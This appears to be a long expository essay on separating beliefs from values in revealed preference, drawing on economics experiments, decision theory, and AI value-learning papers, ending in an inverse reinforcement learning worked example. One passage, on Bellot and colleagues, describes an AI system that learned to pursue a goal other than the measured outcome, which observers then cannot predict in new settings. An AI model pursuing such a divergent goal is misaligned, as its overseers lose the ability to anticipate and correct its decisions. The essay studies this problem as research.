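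The list experiment checks only the stated opinions. A man might still have signed his wife up because he thought the organisers wanted him to, even though he gave up a $5 gift card to do so, and the data on later applications come from what husbands said over the phone. A further experiment avoided most of these problems. A Saudi survey company offered 291 women a day's work, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20 percent more pay. It told all the women that it supported female employment, but told only a random half that 82 percent of young married men agreed with women working outside the home. Of the women who heard this figure, 33 percent chose the mall work, compared with 18 percent of those who did not. According to company records, 27 percent of the women who heard the figure and 15 percent of the others turned up for that work.

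Changed beliefs about the job market probably explain little of the effect. A man who finds that his neighbours approve of working women might conclude that more firms will hire his wife, but Bursztyn and colleagues found that the information barely changed the men's estimates of how many firms had workplaces suited to employing women.

The correction seems to have partly lasted. At the follow-up, informed men guessed that 57 percent of their neighbours would agree that women should be allowed to work outside the home, while uninformed men guessed 44 percent. Both figures are far below the 87 percent who had agreed in the sessions. The informed men might have changed their behaviour more if they had fully absorbed the information.

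About two thirds of the informed men still took the gift card. The information changed the choice of roughly 9 men in every 100. The experiment cannot identify which ones, because nobody knows what a particular informed man would have done without the information. The experiment also does not show that the men who took the card secretly disapprove. Some of their wives may not have wanted a job, and the sign-up recorded only the husband's decision.

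The men's mistake could persist in much the same way as the silent employee's. In another survey, 59 percent of married men said that they and their male friends and relatives discussed the subject rarely or very rarely. Those who discussed it very rarely underestimated support by about 40 percentage points, compared with about 4 points for those who discussed it very often. The men may misjudge support because they rarely discuss the subject, but they may also avoid discussing it because they expect disapproval. *Misperceived Social Norms* does not establish whether the silence or the mistake came first.

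A later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely confirmed that both men and women underestimate support for women working. Answers to its questions about how a mother's job affects her family showed a clearly different pattern. People may therefore misjudge what others think about whether women should be allowed to work, but not necessarily all of their other views on working mothers.

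### Prejudice or a wrong estimate

Economists call it taste-based discrimination when an employer offers one group of workers less than another because he dislikes them, and statistical discrimination when he does so because he expects them to produce less on average. Researchers have usually assumed that such expectations are accurate. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) show that discrimination based on a false expectation can be mistaken for taste-based discrimination, accurate statistical discrimination or a mixture of the two.

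Suppose an employer offers 100 a day to workers from one town and 80 to workers from another. The second town's workers produce 5 less a day on average, but he thinks they produce 15 less, and he takes off another 5 because he dislikes them. An analyst who knows the true output and assumes the employer knows it too will subtract 5 from the gap of 20 and attribute the other 15 to dislike, which is three times the true figure. If someone corrects the employer's estimate and he accepts the correction, his offer rises to 90. The false belief accounted for the 10 that disappears, and the real difference in output and the dislike account for 5 each of the gap that remains.

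The distinction between error and dislike matters to anyone who hopes to close the gap, because accurate figures about output can remove the part due to error but may not change the dislike. The worker is 20 a day worse off whatever the cause. Like the newcomers who gave up on the restaurant, the employer is unlikely to discover his error if his low offers mean few people from the second town ever work for him.

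Bohren and colleagues reviewed empirical papers on discrimination from 1990 to 2018. Most tried to separate dislike from expectation, but fewer than 7 percent considered that the expectation might be wrong. The other papers' conclusions may still be correct, because employers in some of their settings may have judged accurately. But if a paper counted whatever accurate beliefs could not explain as prejudice, its estimate may include honest mistakes. Bohren and colleagues also ran an experiment to illustrate a method for telling apart dislike, accurate expectations and mistaken expectations.

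### Strict judges and mistaken ones

New York City judges decide whether to detain a defendant before trial based on whether they expect the defendant to miss court if released, according to *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024). A judge who detains many people may think a missed court date is a serious harm, or she may overestimate how many defendants would miss theirs.

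Suppose a judge detains a defendant whenever *p* · *L* > *d*, where *p* is her estimate of the chance that the defendant will miss a court date, *L* is how bad she thinks that would be, and *d* is how bad she thinks it is to detain someone. She therefore detains everyone whose risk she puts above *d*/*L*. A strict judge with accurate beliefs might set this threshold at 0.1, while a more lenient judge might set it at 0.3 but believe every risk is three times its true size. Both would detain the same defendants, those whose true risk is above 0.1.

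Correcting the lenient judge's beliefs would reveal the difference, but researchers usually have only court records. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) sets out conditions under which such records can show that a decision maker mispredicts, and derives a statistical test. Researchers look for decisions that no set of values could justify if the predictions were accurate. Suppose a judge releases defendants with a true risk of 30 percent and detains others with a true risk of 15 percent. No single risk threshold produces that pattern, so strictness cannot explain it, and she must be ranking the two groups wrongly.

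To draw this conclusion, the researcher has to assume that whatever separates the groups affects only the judge's prediction and not how much she minds detaining them. If the released defendants are mostly parents of small children, for example, she may have ranked the risks correctly and released the parents for their children's sake.

Nobody can observe, either, whether a detained defendant would have come to court. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), who also studied New York, addressed this problem by using the fact that courts assign defendants to bail judges more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore face similar groups of people, so the behaviour of defendants released by lenient judges gives some indication of how those detained by strict judges would have behaved if released.

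Rambachan found that "a substantial portion" of New York judges make systematic mistakes, as The Jerusalem Post reported. The test can still miss judges whose predictions are badly wrong. The lenient judge who triples every risk would pass, because that judge still ranks defendants correctly.

Arnold and colleagues estimate that racial discrimination accounts for more than two thirds of the average gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York. They did not try to separate the sources of that discrimination, and their term "racial bias" covers both a judge's preferences and inaccurate stereotypes. That is reasonable for measuring unequal treatment, but the estimate cannot show how much of the gap would disappear if judges had accurate beliefs.

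### When the fear is accurate

People also act to avoid outcomes that really would happen. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students. The experimenters asked users how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using the platform. They would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to students who had asked for that much or less. A student did best to state her true figure, because her answer affected whether she got an offer but not how large it was.

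The researchers then asked how much users would need to be paid to deactivate if the other participants at their university were also asked to deactivate. Finally, they asked what users would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants deactivate, including themselves. The average answers were as follows.

| Who deactivates for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
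| The student, with other participants also asked to | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participants at the university | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user would rather that nobody on campus had the app. She values staying on it $55 more than leaving alone, but $24 less than having everyone leave, so leaving alone is $79 worse for her than having everyone leave. For Instagram, the difference is $53. A conventional study would stop at the first row and conclude that students value TikTok highly. Among users who wanted a platform gone, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, which 76 percent of these Instagram users and 40 percent of these TikTok users gave.

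An earlier version of the study, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, sets out the logic formally. Let *u*(1, *X*) be a person's wellbeing if she uses a free platform that a share *X* of other people use, and *u*(0, *X*) her wellbeing if she does not. She is in what the researchers call a product market trap when

*u*(1, *X*) > *u*(0, *X*) and *u*(1, *X*) < *u*(0, 0).

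The student is better off using TikTok while others do, but she would be better off still if nobody used it. This doesn't depend on a false belief. Even if she learned that most of her fellow students also wished TikTok would disappear, she would still miss their messages and jokes if she left alone. To change what she does, someone would have to change her options, for example by arranging for everyone to leave together.

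The Saudi husbands were in a different position because they feared other men's disapproval. Once a man learned that most of the others approved, he had less to fear, even if no one else changed their behaviour. A student who learns what others privately want gains much less, because her loss depends on where they spend their time.

It remains uncertain whether the students' fear of exclusion is accurate, as the 2023 version acknowledges. If a student knew in advance that her friends would simply text her after she left, she might leave for much less than $55. The experiment shows that many users want to avoid being left out, but it doesn't show how much leaving would exclude them.

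The size of the trap is also uncertain. Judging by the payments, 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would be better off if everyone on campus deactivated. But when asked directly, 33 percent of TikTok users and 57 percent of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the platform. According to the 2023 version, only about half of the users invited were willing to give their account names and take part, so the participants may not represent students in general. As a check, the researchers asked the same questions about map apps, which people use for reasons other than fear of being left out. Only 5 percent of respondents wanted a world without them, so the results for TikTok and Instagram do not seem to reflect a general dislike of phone apps.

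### Acting under threat

Someone with accurate beliefs may also face options that another person has deliberately made bad. Stafford's *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice* retells an example from a 2006 book by Tom Slee. A man falls down a well in remote country, and his friend offers to throw him a rope for $1,000,000. The man has no false belief to correct. He would much rather have the rope for nothing, but he pays. His choice shows that he would rather lose the money than die, but it does not show that he thinks the price is fair.

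Threats can make people hide what they want. The primatologist Frans de Waal described subordinate male chimpanzees who covered their erections with a hand when a dominant male appeared while they were courting a female. They had good reason to expect an attack. Someone who saw only what the dominant male saw would wrongly conclude that they had no interest in mating. People who face punishment for a desire, a faith or a political opinion can do the same, and accurate information about the danger would only give them more reason to hide it. To learn what they want, an observer would have to see what they do once the threat is gone.

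Even that may not be enough if the threat has lasted for years. Someone who has had to act for that long as though a desire were shameful may come to believe that it is, and may sincerely deny having it. Lifting the punishment changes her options at once, but her attitude may take much longer to change, if it changes at all.

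## Why choices alone cannot separate beliefs from values

The silent employee compares silence, worth 0 to her, with speaking, worth *v* − *p* · *L*, where *p* is her estimate of the chance of humiliation and *L* is how bad humiliation would be for her. *p* and *L* affect her choice only through their product. That product is 0.6 × 10 = 6 for the employee with the false belief and 0.02 × 300 = 6 for the employee with great dread. A *p* of 0.3 and an *L* of 20 would lead to the same behaviour.

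An observer who sat through years of meetings could estimate *v* − *p* · *L* more and more precisely, but she still could not tell how much of the total came from a dislike of speaking, or how the rest divided between belief and dread. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, which means that even unlimited data of the same kind could not single out one explanation, although data of a different kind sometimes can.

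### Two tests for the silent employee

Suppose the chair makes humiliation impossible, perhaps by reading comments aloud without names, and the employee knows this. The term *p* · *L* disappears, and contributing is worth *v* to her. In a separate test, humiliation stays possible, but she accepts the correction described earlier, that its true chance is 0.02. With β = 1, the softmax rule predicts the following rates of speaking.

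| Explanation of the silence | Before either test | Humiliation impossible | True chance learned and believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 2% | 88% | 86% |
| Dislike of speaking | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Accurate belief and great dread | 2% | 88% | 2% |

The anonymous comments identify the employee who dislikes speaking, whom the correction alone could not distinguish from the one with great dread. An observer who ran both tests would get a different pair of results for each of the three, and the rates differ so much that a handful of meetings would usually be enough to tell the employees apart.

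In principle the tests also reveal the employee's estimate itself. Under the softmax rule, the log-odds of speaking, ln(P / (1 − P)), equal β times the expected value of speaking. Write ℓ₀ for the log-odds before either test, ℓ₁ for the log-odds when humiliation is impossible, and ℓ₂ for the log-odds after the correction. Then ℓ₁ − ℓ₀ = β · *p* · *L* and ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ = β · 0.02 · *L*, so

*p* = 0.02 · (ℓ₁ − ℓ₀) / (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂).

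For the employee with the false belief, this gives 0.02 × 6 / 0.2 = 0.6, which is correct, and the observer does not need to know β or *L* to calculate it. The tests are good at telling the three explanations apart, but measuring accurately how wrong she is would take thousands of meetings, because the 0.2 corresponds to the small difference between speaking 88 percent and 86 percent of the time.

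The predictions also depend on her following the softmax rule and on the tests not changing her values. If she wants credit for her ideas, for example, an anonymous comment is worth less to her than a spoken one. She might then stay quiet in the first test, and the observer would wrongly conclude that she does not want to contribute.

### Beliefs and values that trade off exactly

The same problem arises in almost any choice under uncertainty. Let a state be one of the ways the world might be, and let an act lead to some outcome in each state. The expected value of an act *f* is

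EV(*f*) = Σ P(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*), *s*),

where the sum runs over the states, *f*(*s*) is the outcome of the act in state *s*, and *u*(*x*, *s*) is the value of outcome *x* in that state. Economists speak of state-dependent utility when the same outcome can be worth more in one state than in another. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, give the example of insurance for things nobody can replace, such as life, health and heirlooms.

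Suppose we now multiply the probability of each state *s* by any positive number *k*(*s*), then divide the results by their total, *K*, so that they again add up to 1. We also divide the value of every outcome in state *s* by the same *k*(*s*). The factors *k*(*s*) cancel, so the expected value of every act is its old expected value divided by *K*. The same act therefore still has the highest expected value, and an observer who saw every possible choice between acts could not tell the new beliefs and values from the old ones.

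The employee with the false belief is an example. Her colleagues are either hostile, and will laugh if she speaks, or friendly. She puts the chance that they are hostile at 0.6. Speaking is worth 2 − 10 = −8 to her if they are hostile and 2 if they are friendly. The table compares her with a woman who has accurate beliefs but whose different values lead her to the same choice.

| | Employee with the false belief | Her accurate double |
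|---|---|---|
| Chance that colleagues are hostile | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Value of speaking if they are hostile | −8 | −240 |
| Chance that colleagues are friendly | 0.4 | 0.98 |
| Value of speaking if they are friendly | 2 | 0.82 |
| Expected value of speaking | −4 | −4 |

The double is harder to detect than the employee with great dread. When the chair makes humiliation impossible, contributing is worth 2 to the employee with the false belief, whatever her colleagues are like. The same rescaling makes it worth 60 to her double if they are hostile and 0.82 if they are friendly. Since the double gives hostility a probability of only 0.02, the expected value is also 2, and both women contribute 88 percent of the time. Bets don't separate them either. If a prize is paid only when colleagues are hostile and winning it is worth 1 to the first woman, its expected value to her is 0.6. Winning the same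 prize is worth 30 to her double, so its expected value to her is 0.02 × 30, which is also 0.6.

Most people would dismiss the double by relying on a view about what people plausibly value, which none of her choices between acts supports. They would find it strange that an anonymous comment is worth over seventy times as much to her when her colleagues are hostile. In other cases, both explanations are ordinary. A man who buys no life insurance may feel sure that he will not die this year, or he may not care what happens to his money once he is dead.

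The economist Kenneth Arrow claimed in 1974 that observation cannot uniquely separate tastes from beliefs when utility depends on the state of the world. Karni and Schmeidler replied that this depends on what one may assume about behaviour. They proposed also using a person's preferences under probabilities other than her own. For example, before hearing the forecast, a football fan can say whether she would go to the stadium or watch on television if the chance of rain were 15 percent. If such answers are consistent with her actual choices in the way Karni and Schmeidler's axioms require, the answers and choices together determine both her probabilities and her values.

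The second test uses the same idea. When both are told that the chance of hostile colleagues is 0.02, the employee with the false belief starts speaking, but her double, who already believed this, stays silent.

Karni and Schmeidler admit that some of the comparisons they need are odd, such as sitting in the stadium in the rain against watching at home while the sun shines. Nobody faces that choice, because nobody chooses the weather. They answer that people do sometimes choose between different odds, as when a traveller cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land. But her choice is informative only if the observer knows how risky she thinks each option is, and the observer does not know this about a traveller with an exaggerated fear of flying.

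Later work has refined the conditions but still needs some extra assumption or extra data. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, required a person's actual preferences to be consistent with her preferences under one hypothetical set of probabilities. According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), their method depends on an arbitrary choice of those probabilities and so does not guarantee a unique answer, while a version of Karni and Schmeidler's earlier system does guarantee one. Baccelli (2017), in *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, claims that any complete solution needs preferences that extend beyond choices. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, instead adds a second uncertain event in which the person has no stake once the original state is settled. He infers her beliefs about this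 event in each state, then uses them to work out her beliefs about the states.

Economists can also ask people what they expect. In *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004), Charles Manski points out that observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, and that researchers commonly deal with this by assuming what the expectations are. He concludes that it would be better to measure them by asking people to state probabilities. An employee who answers "60 percent" is probably neither the one with great dread nor the accurate double. Her answer is still imperfect evidence, as the experiment with spiders showed.

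### Any reward function fits any behaviour

All the explanations so far assume that the employee more or less does what she thinks best. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens when an observer does not assume this. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the reward function into a policy. A policy is a rule that gives her action in every situation. The planner contains all her biases and false beliefs. They assume the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so no further observation could help.

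Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. To prove this, they choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is. If an observer may assume any planner, a person who never speaks might value speaking, silence, something unrelated or nothing at all.

Armstrong and Mindermann identify three "degenerate" pairs that fit every policy and give the observer no information. The examples below apply these pairs to an employee who never speaks.

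| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean for the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the observed policy regardless of reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and stays silent anyway |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does, at every moment |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She does what she least wants, at every moment |

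The middle row is close to the crudest reading of revealed preference, in which every act shows what the agent wanted and nobody makes mistakes.

An AI system that tried to help the employee without knowing her reward function could do serious harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this harm by regret, the difference between the total reward the best policy would achieve and the total the system's policy achieves. They use a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy the system follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible under any policy and any reward function.

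A small example shows where the half comes from. Suppose an assistant decides whether to give the employee a speaking slot. If she wants one, getting it is worth 1 to her and not getting it is worth −1. If she doesn't want one, these values are reversed. If the assistant always gives her a slot, its regret is 0 if she wants it and 2 if she doesn't. If it tosses a coin, its regret is 1 either way. The two regrets always add up to 2, because reversing the sign of the rewards turns the best policy into the worst, so no strategy can bring both below 1. The same reasoning applies to any reward function and its opposite.

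The bound is a worst case over all conceivable reward functions, including many that no human has ever had, so it does not estimate how badly a real assistant would do. It does show that an observer who assumes nothing about the employee's planner has no protection against the worst case.

### Why simplicity does not help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann found that applying this preference to pairs of planners and reward functions favours the degenerate pairs over the right one. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair.

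If a planner and reward function fit a policy, applying the planner to the reward function reproduces that policy. The shortest program for the pair therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. A degenerate pair consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, such as "take the action with the highest reward", so its program is close to the shortest possible.

A pair that people would find reasonable probably needs much more, because it has to record how far each bias distorts each decision. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment on anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as rational, though judgements about this vary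 between cultures and even within one person from day to day.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture. They cannot prove that reasonable pairs are complex without a formal definition of "reasonable", and anyone who had that definition would have largely solved the original problem. Complexity also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the right pair, but they would need to know the right pair already.

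A second result does not depend on the conjecture. If a planner and reward function fit the policy, we can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward function it receives. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same. The new pair adds only a couple of minus signs, which makes it about as simple as the original, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

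For the employee with the false belief, the opposite pair describes someone who hates contributing and wants to be humiliated. Speaking is worth −2 + 0.6 × 10 = 4 to her, but she stays silent because she always picks the option she values less. An assistant that accepted this description would try to help her by getting people to laugh at her. The two tests do not rule the description out, because this person would behave exactly as the original employee does in both.

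Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example in which two opposite accounts are both believable. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which loses only if he has two particular cards. That is unlikely given the cards, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that he probably has the weaker hand. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he has the cards he needs. In this hand, the two accounts give Alice reward functions that are exact negatives of each other, along with different beliefs about Bob's cards.

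One could learn more by watching Alice in a game where she knew Bob's hand. If she still called when she was certain to win, she would seem to want the money. Even this inference assumes that Alice tries to get what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a premise a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what counts as a person's error or value that cannot be learned from observation alone. People make these assumptions constantly, and they must share many of them, because they often agree about when someone else has acted irrationally.

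### Predicting people and helping them

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without theorems in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines a computer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the easy version because real systems have limited computing power and have data on only a little of what people do. He thinks even this version is far from solved.

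Christiano argues that a machine that only has to match an expert can copy her, so a more accurate model of her behaviour is always better. But a perfectly accurate model of the silent employee predicts silence. To help her do better than she does alone, the machine needs a model of which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of a person's errors "the main affair", though many researchers had treated it as a detail.

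Standard machine learning improves a model by rewarding accurate predictions. A model that attributes the employee's silence to a false belief may predict her behaviour as well as one that attributes it to dislike, so this kind of training does not favour either. Christiano also doubts that studying the brain would show which explanation is right. The most principled answer to what the human brain is optimising may be something like reproductive success, and few people would want a machine to pursue that for them.

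He makes an exception for narrow tasks. Someone driving from one place to another is roughly rational, and a simple model of her errors is about right, so a machine can infer her goal well enough. He does not expect this to work for designing a city or running a company. An employee's decision to speak in a meeting is narrow in one sense, but her mistake about it is large and systematic, so treating her errors as random slips would still lead to the wrong conclusion about what she wants.

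Asking people what they want gives the machine more evidence, which it must interpret. The employee may tell a friend that she would love to speak up. *Learning (meta-)preferences* considers cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which models a human as knowing her true reward function and wanting to maximise it. That design does not favour what people say over what they do, so a machine could conclude either that the employee wants to speak or that she wants to stay silent. The post proposes counting something as a bias only if the person, at some level, regards it as one. Its examples include "bias because of worry". Under this rule, the employee's fear counts as a bias if she wishes she were less afraid, but the rule is itself a normative assumption.

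### The gambler's fallacy

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin are much more optimistic in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008). They argue that economists have always relied on assumptions that choices cannot test. Suppose a woman always chooses cake over a painful death. She might still be happiest if someone imposed a painful death on her without asking. Her choices could never refute this, because an outcome she chooses is not imposed on her. Economists assume it is false because it is absurd, and Kőszegi and Rabin think economists may also make assumptions about people's mistakes if those are equally reasonable.

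In one approach, an economist first makes a modest assumption about a person's preferences so that she can infer the person's beliefs from their bets. She then compares those beliefs with the true probabilities. If they differ, she looks for a theory of the mistake that also explains the person's behaviour elsewhere.

Their main example is a fair coin. Someone can bet on heads, which wins $1 with probability 0.55 if heads comes up, or on tails, which wins $1 with probability 0.45 if tails comes up. Since the coin is fair, tails is the worse bet. If she prefers a higher chance of winning and does not care about the coin for its own sake, she will bet on tails only if she thinks the chance of tails is above 0.55.

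A more refined bet can reveal the exact probability a person assigns to an outcome. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine a woman who puts the chance of tails at 0.5 before seeing any flips, 0.55 after six heads in a row, and 0.45 after six tails in a row. It is far more natural to say that she commits the gambler's fallacy, the mistake of thinking that a run of one result makes the other more likely, than to say that she enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads and on heads after a run of tails. But an economist determined to avoid talk of mistakes could give the second explanation.

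Once the economist knows this, he can learn what the woman likes from her other choices. Suppose that after six heads she chooses to receive blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and that after six tails she chooses the reverse. Both times she chooses to get blueberries on the result she thinks more likely, so she prefers them to huckleberries. Someone who thought she bet as she did because she likes coin flips to change could not infer from these choices which berries she prefers.

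The mistake and the preference can then both be inferred from the same data. Kőszegi and Rabin compare Giles, who treats the coin as fair, with Fiona, who commits the gambler's fallacy. Both value amounts of money by their square root, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. After six heads, Fiona would rather have $9 on heads and $11 on tails than $11 on heads and $9.10 on tails, although the second gamble pays more on average. An analyst who assumed that she knew the odds would find this puzzling. But her choice fits the same attitude to money as Giles's if she believes the probability of heads is 0.45 and of tails 0.55.

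Kőszegi and Rabin's coin example is a good answer to anyone who thinks that allowing for mistakes makes preferences unknowable. It is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, which claims only that inferring preferences requires assumptions like the ones Kőszegi and Rabin make. They assume that people want more money and don't care how a coin lands, and they would rather explain behaviour by a theory of error that works in many settings than by an unusual taste. Few people would dispute these assumptions for coin flips.

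Fear is a harder case because a frightened person does care about the event. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that their method for eliciting beliefs fails when someone already has a stake in the outcome. If the stock market falls, an investor with money in it will be poorer and an extra dollar will matter more to her, so her bets on a fall reflect her need for money as well as her beliefs. The silent employee has a stake in whether people laugh at her. If they do, winning a bet on it might mean more to her because she has been humiliated, or she might be too upset to enjoy the money. Either effect would distort the probability that an observer inferred from her bets.

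When people wrongly predict their own choices, we may need to know why they were wrong to tell whether the planned or the actual choice better serves their interests. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetic, and would choose that now, but who asks for anaesthetic when the time comes. She may have been unable to imagine the pain beforehand, in which case her later choice is the better guide to her interests. But if she knew what she wanted and lost her resolve, the earlier choice is the better guide. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest looking for further behaviour that the two explanations predict differently, as economists do with any other rival theories.

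### What the theorems leave untouched

Armstrong and Mindermann's results assume an observer who predicts behaviour perfectly, so they do not limit how well behaviour can be predicted. They also leave open the possibility that there is a fact about what the employee wants. Two people with the same policy can have quite different mental processes, and Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that someone who could read Alice's decision procedure might see whether she was after Bob's money or his affection. That person would first have to work out which parts of the procedure represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner, which is itself a hard problem in a human brain.

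The theorems also leave open how strong the assumptions need to be. Many possible assumptions about the planner are weaker than full rationality, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal ones, together with enough data, will be enough. An observer who assumes only that the employee usually prefers what she expects to be better can rule out the pair with the opposite reward function and the pair in which the employee wants nothing. The observer can then use the two tests, or a field experiment that corrects people's beliefs, to choose among the remaining explanations. Some algorithms build in assumptions of this kind.

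But if the observer wrongly assumes that the employee knows the odds, she will rule out the true explanation of the silence, and more data will make her more confident in a false one.

### Inferring beliefs when the values are known

If an agent's values were known, an observer could infer more about its beliefs from its behaviour, though less than one might expect. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an AI system that chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts will be best. They assume that an observer sees each decision, its circumstances, and how well it turned out by the system's own standard, and that the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it learned. They ask what the observer can infer about the system's choices in a new environment.

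Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a separate drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two models of the disease agree on everything the observer has seen. In one, the first treatment would help 20 percent of these patients and the second 80 percent. In the other, the first would help 80 percent and the second 40 percent. The AI might have learned either model, so the observer cannot tell which treatment it will recommend.

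The past data do narrow the possibilities. Before the observer looks at them, the advantage the system expects from the second treatment over the first could lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Afterwards, it could lie between −0.4 and 0.8. Because that range still includes zero, she can rule out neither treatment. In other cases the range lies entirely above or below zero, so she can be certain that the system will avoid a particular decision. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for this. If the system knows only that something about the environment has changed, but not how, the data do not let her rule out any decision.

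*General agents contain world models* (2025) presents an algorithm that recovers an agent's own model of the world with bounded error. The algorithm requires the agent's behaviour to be highly consistent with such a model, but the agent need not act perfectly on its beliefs.

Bellot and colleagues then consider a system that has learned to pursue something other than the measured outcome. If the observer doesn't know how the system's goal relates to that outcome, she can infer nothing about its choices in the new environment. If she knows that the two usually agree, she can infer something. Suppose that when the measured outcome is good, the system counts it as good at least 90 percent of the time. The range for the second treatment's advantage is then −0.64 to 0.82, a little wider than before.

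The silent employee's colleagues are in the weaker position, because nobody has measured what she values. If they knew that she rated humiliation at −10 and speaking otherwise at +2, they could infer from her silence that she put the risk at about 0.6. If they knew her estimate of the risk, they would still have to separate her dislike of speaking from her dread of humiliation.

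## What inverse reinforcement learning infers when it assumes correct beliefs

To infer the silent employee's values from her silence, her colleagues would need to know how likely she thinks humiliation is. Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that her estimate is the same as the observer's. This assumption is harmless if her beliefs are accurate, but if she thinks a 2 percent risk is 60 percent, it produces a confident and mistaken account of what she wants.

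### The procedure

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 2000. Economists had been working on nearly the same problem since the 1980s, under the name "dynamic discrete choice". *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and shows that they developed closely related mathematics.

The observer starts with a world model. It lists the possible states, the actions open to the agent in each, and the probability *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. She also chooses a family of candidate reward functions that differ in a few adjustable numbers. For each candidate, she calculates how good every action would be for an agent with that reward function:

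Q(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · V(*s*′).

Here *r* is the immediate reward, V(*s*′) is the value of carrying on from the next state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The softmax rule turns these values into a probability for each action. The observer multiplies the probabilities of all the actions she saw to get the candidate's likelihood. The fitted reward function is the candidate with the highest likelihood. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), most algorithms search for it by repeated adjustment.

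A fitted reward function is useful because it can predict behaviour in new circumstances. A robot that only copies an expert driver can fail at an intersection the expert never visited. Economists face the same problem with untried policies. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and Rawat and Rust note that the tax has varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. Economists therefore estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to predict behaviour under other taxes. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. It used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

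### Where the assumption enters

The probabilities *p* in the formula describe how the agent plans, so they should be the agent's own. The observer usually has only hers, which she gets from records of what followed each action or from a simulator she wrote. When she uses them in the formula, she assumes that the agent believes them too.

Economists call this assumption "rational expectations", and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong one. It is attractive because it removes an unknown. Once the observer has fixed *p*, she can attribute whatever remains unexplained to the reward function. But if the agent's beliefs are wrong, she also attributes their effects to the reward function.

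### Fitting the silent employee

Suppose an observer knows that the true chance of humiliation is 0.02. She gives silence the value 0, as before, and assumes β = 1. Each meeting is a separate decision, so the term for the future drops out, and speaking is worth *v* − 0.02 · *L* to an employee who believes the true figure. If the employee speaks at *k* meetings out of *n*, the likelihood of a candidate is

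P^*k* · (1 − P)^(*n* − *k*), where P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*v* − 0.02 · *L*))).

The likelihood of the observed behaviour is highest when P equals the share of meetings at which she spoke. The employee with the false belief speaks at about 1.8 percent of meetings, so the best fit requires *v* − 0.02 · *L* = −4. Many pairs of *v* and *L* satisfy this equation, so the observer has to fix one to estimate the other.

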